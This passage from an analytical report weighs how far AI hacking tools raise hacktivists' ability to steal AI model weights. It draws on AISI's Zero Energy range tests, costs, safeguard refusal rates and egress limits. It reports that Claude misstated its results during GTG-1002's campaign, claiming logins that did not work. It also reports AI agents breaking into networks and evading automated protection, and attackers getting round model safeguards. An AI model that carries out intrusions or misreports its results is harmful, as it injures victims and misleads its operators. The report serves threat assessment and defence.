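AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections and followed many standard defensive practices. AISI did not deliberately build in a way through it. The models had no login credentials, and their task was to take administrative control of the research section.

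AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

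Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model that succeeds only 80% of the time would succeed in all twelve about one time in fifteen. Even so, the change since April is very large. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy resembles the task of stealing model weights more closely than any earlier test, because the target was in a research network that the company had separated from its offices. Phineas Fisher took a month to get from Hacking Team's commercial network to its source code, and relied on a bridge that the administrators had left between the two networks. The Astra models typically reached the research section in less than two days, although the test's designers had left no such shortcut.

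### What made the test easier

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence about moving through a network but weak evidence about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

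AISI had also switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the models in public use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that helped the attacker. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the newest security updates. Most importantly, the network ran automated protection but had no security team to notice and respond to an attack.

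Other features of the test may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, which gave the models less to search, but it had no real users whose carelessness they could exploit.

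A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular provides some evidence about detection. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on easy challenges of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard challenges of 17% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". On tasks that tested evasion, however, the two models scored almost the same, 51% and 52%.

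### What $168 buys

These costs are small compared with the budgets in RAND's operational capacity (OC) classes. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 could pay for five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs, and an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59. If money were the only obstacle, almost any hacktivist group could carry out an attack of this kind.

A real attack would cost more than a test because the attackers would have to research the victim, hide where the traffic came from, and pay for runs that failed or that a defender interrupted. They would also need a model that wouldn't refuse the work. But the price still matters, because OC3's budget of up to $1 million goes mostly on skilled labour, and a group that can replace some of that labour for $168 no longer needs most of the money.

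### Attackers who have used AI

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected logins and helped break into networks. It then helped choose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and drafted the demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal directed the operation and gave the model standing instructions.

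This attacker threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypting them. Apart from the motive and the demand for money, the operation was a series of hack-and-leaks, and one person used AI to do what Anthropic thought would otherwise have taken a team. A hacktivist could copy the approach without the ransom notes. The AI also helped sort files, which hacktivists have often struggled to do, as AntiSec did with Stratfor's emails.

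The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 was more ambitious. In November 2025 Anthropic said the group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, including mapping networks, testing stolen logins and sorting data. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the AI, and stepped in at four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the use of a stolen login or decide what to take.

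Only a handful of the 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found logins that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Newer models are much more capable, so the low success rate is a poor guide to 2026, and the division of labour between Claude and its operators is more informative. GTG-1002's operators knew which organisations were worth attacking and could tell a real discovery from a false one. A beginner with the same tool would have lacked both skills.

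Criminals continued to use AI hacking tools in 2026. The Aurora ransomware group was using a coding agent by August, and in September the firm Gambit Security reported that attackers had breached 27 companies with open-source agents. An agent is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. Nobody can revoke open-source agent software once people have copied it, but the model it runs on may still belong to a company that can close their account. Twenty-seven victims is a lot for a small operation, but attackers who accept any victim can reach that number without being able to breach a specific company they have chosen in advance.

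The AI agent system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI models. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Hacktivists use the same methods. Even a model that can do original research will try an exposed password first, and it can search for one in far more places than a person can.

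The NCSC predicted in January 2024 that AI would lower the barrier for hacktivists, novice criminals and hackers for hire. Anthropic confirmed in its September 2026 threat report that politically motivated individuals have misused its models. But the large hacktivist thefts described earlier can be explained without AI, because LulzSec and Fisher worked before AI hacking tools existed and the reported way into Aeroflot did not require them. AI would therefore add to an ability that some hacktivists already have.

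### Which models hacktivists can use

The strongest models are commercial, and their developers try to stop customers from using them for attacks. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The company offers a version with fewer restrictions to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme, and monitors how they use it.

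These restrictions are tight enough to frustrate defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them found that frontier models often refused their requests. A hacktivist with no employer to vouch for them would do worse. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters because an attacker can try again. But an intrusion takes a long series of requests, and each one gives the company another chance to notice and close the account.

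Using a commercial model also leaves a record of the attack with a company that has strong reasons to help the police. Anthropic investigated GTG-1002 for about ten days, banning its accounts and warning victims as it identified them. The developer of a hosted model can see an attacker's plans much as the FBI could through Monsegur, so the model would be an especially poor tool for attacking that developer. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April apparently understood that the developer could see their activity, which would explain why they avoided hacking tasks.

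Open-weight models leave no such record with their developers, and users can train away the refusals, but Epoch AI estimates that these models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview was in April should have appeared by about November 2026, and one equivalent to GPT-6.2 Astra would follow in May or June 2027.

Those dates could easily be wrong. AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap since 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months, but warned that this did not predict whether they would match the recent jumps. The developers of open-weight models may lack the computing power, or may decide not to release a model with such abilities. For now, a hacktivist can use the newest models with safeguards or older ones without them. An older model is enough to steal from a badly run company, but much less likely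 to be enough to steal from an AI developer.

### Whether defenders gain as much

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. Defenders can use the same models, and AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an official case study, describes how the British government has been trying out frontier models in its own defences.

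Software updates already show the benefits for defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. By early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. This is some evidence that defenders have kept up so far, although long intrusions take months to discover.

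An update protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Organisations that take a month to install updates will therefore be in more danger, even as software improves. The danger is greatest for industrial systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that operators who cannot install updates within three days should focus on taking their equipment off the public internet. GhostSec spent years looking for industrial equipment exposed this way, and AI would let a group like it find more.

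Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because attackers can use it more freely. An attacker can run an agent on somebody else's network and accept that it may break something. A company that gave an agent the same freedom on its own network might cause the outage it was trying to prevent, so it has to go through approvals and trials first.

Chismon's argument applies better to a hospital or a railway than to a leading AI company. An AI company has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to search its own network for weaknesses, with the safeguards off and no need to hide. A hacktivist using an open-weight model would have one that is more than half a year older. The company must still find and fix every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one. But it can start with the easy routes, which hacktivists have nearly always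 used.

### Secrecy, patience and insiders

AI can help hacktivists keep their work secret, which partly answers another argument sceptics can make, that it does not supply what hacktivist groups most obviously lack. LulzSec's members had to trust one another, while Fisher apparently had no partners in the break-ins. If AI lets one person do the work of six, there are five fewer potential informants. That advantage mostly disappears if the person uses a commercial model instead of running an open-weight one privately.

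AI agents can also do monotonous work, such as keeping access to many networks alive, which the Cyber Partisans say they struggle to find skilled people to do. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of about $11 an hour, an hour of this work every day for three months would cost roughly $980. Running the agent continuously over those three months would cost about $23,600, which is beyond an OC2 budget but trivial for OC3.

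AI does not give hacktivists the restraint to leave a network alone when acting would be risky, or to stay quiet after a success. Many hacktivist groups exist to get attention. The test runs on Zero Energy lasted hours or days on a network with no human defenders, so they are not evidence that a model could stay hidden in a company's network for months. Irregular's evasion scores give some reason to doubt that one could. A fast agent may also produce more failed logins and unusual connections in a day than a careful person does in a month.

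Speed could help an attacker who expects to be discovered. If an agent worked overnight, the data might be gone before the security team arrived in the morning. This would work against a company like Stratfor, but an AI developer can slow even a skilled attacker by limiting outgoing data. At 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 18.5 days. If an agent took 15.4 hours to reach the weights, copying would make up about 97% of the total time, and a better model could shorten only the other 3%. To go faster, the thief would have to get round the limit or find another copy of the weights outside it. A good enough model might do that, which is a reason to build such limits into hardware, as RAND recommends.

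An insider is the hardest resource for AI tools to replace. The NCSC noted in 2024 that AI would help with social engineering, or manipulating people, and a model can write convincing messages to hundreds of employees in any language. It could also help a group impersonate a colleague or identify someone unhappy at work. But an employee would still have to decide to break the law, and because Anthropic requires a second approval, a group would have to trick or win over two people.

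### How far AI moves a group up the scale

The table shows what AI contributed to each part of an intrusion by December 2026. The entries for the strongest models assume the attacker can use one without its safeguards.

| Part of the intrusion | What AI can do | What the group must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Gather public information | A motive and a sensible choice |
| Getting in | Find exposed logins, exploit known flaws and write deceptive messages; the strongest models can find some zero-days | A usable model and somewhere to launch the attack |
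| Gaining permissions and finding the data | Nearly all of it on an unwatched network | Checks on the model's results |
| Staying hidden | Get past some automated protection; unproven against a security team | Restraint, and a decision about when to stop |
| Getting past staff approvals | Help to deceive people | An insider, or a successful deception of several employees |
| Copying the data out | Automate the transfer | Storage and enough time before anyone notices |
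| Using what was stolen | Sort, search and translate documents | A publisher, and hardware if the group wants to run stolen weights |

AI clearly improves the technical steps in the middle. In the four-step example used earlier, a group with a 30% chance at each step had a 0.8% chance of stealing the weights. Suppose AI raised the first two steps, getting in and gaining permissions, to 70% but left the chances of reaching the weights and getting them out at 30%. The result would be

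0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.044, or about 4.4%.

That is more than five times the original chance, but an attempt would still fail about 19 times in 20. If AI also raised the chance of success at the third step to 70%, the overall chance would be about 10%. These numbers are illustrative and leave out any improvement in the company's defences, but they show why a large gain in hacking skill can produce a much smaller gain in successful thefts of weights.

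RAND's 2024 definitions class attackers by what people with certain resources could do. By that standard, AI can lift a determined OC1 attacker to OC2 against an ordinary company. One person with limited expertise can now get much of the technical ability of a capable professional for a few hundred dollars, if they can find a model that will do the work. Most hacktivist groups would probably not use AI this way, because they want quick publicity and a DDoS attack already provides that. AI will change only the few groups that already wanted to steal something but lacked the skill.

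The step from OC2 to OC3 is harder. A skilled individual like Fisher, using a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra but without safeguards, could plausibly match the technical work of ten professionals. AI now seems able to help find zero-days, one of the abilities that separate the two classes in RAND's scores. But it helps little with bribery and cooperation, where the two classes differ most. Such a person would reach OC3 at breaking into networks but remain at OC2 at recruiting people.

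That would let hacktivists steal from many companies they could not have broken into before, including some that supply AI developers. It would probably not be enough against a developer that actually meets RAND's SL3, the level designed to stop OC3 attackers. Such a developer's margin of safety is thinner than it was in April 2026, and it will shrink again if an open-weight model reaches the level of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027. A test like Zero Energy with a human security team defending the network would show how much of that margin is left better than any existing result does.
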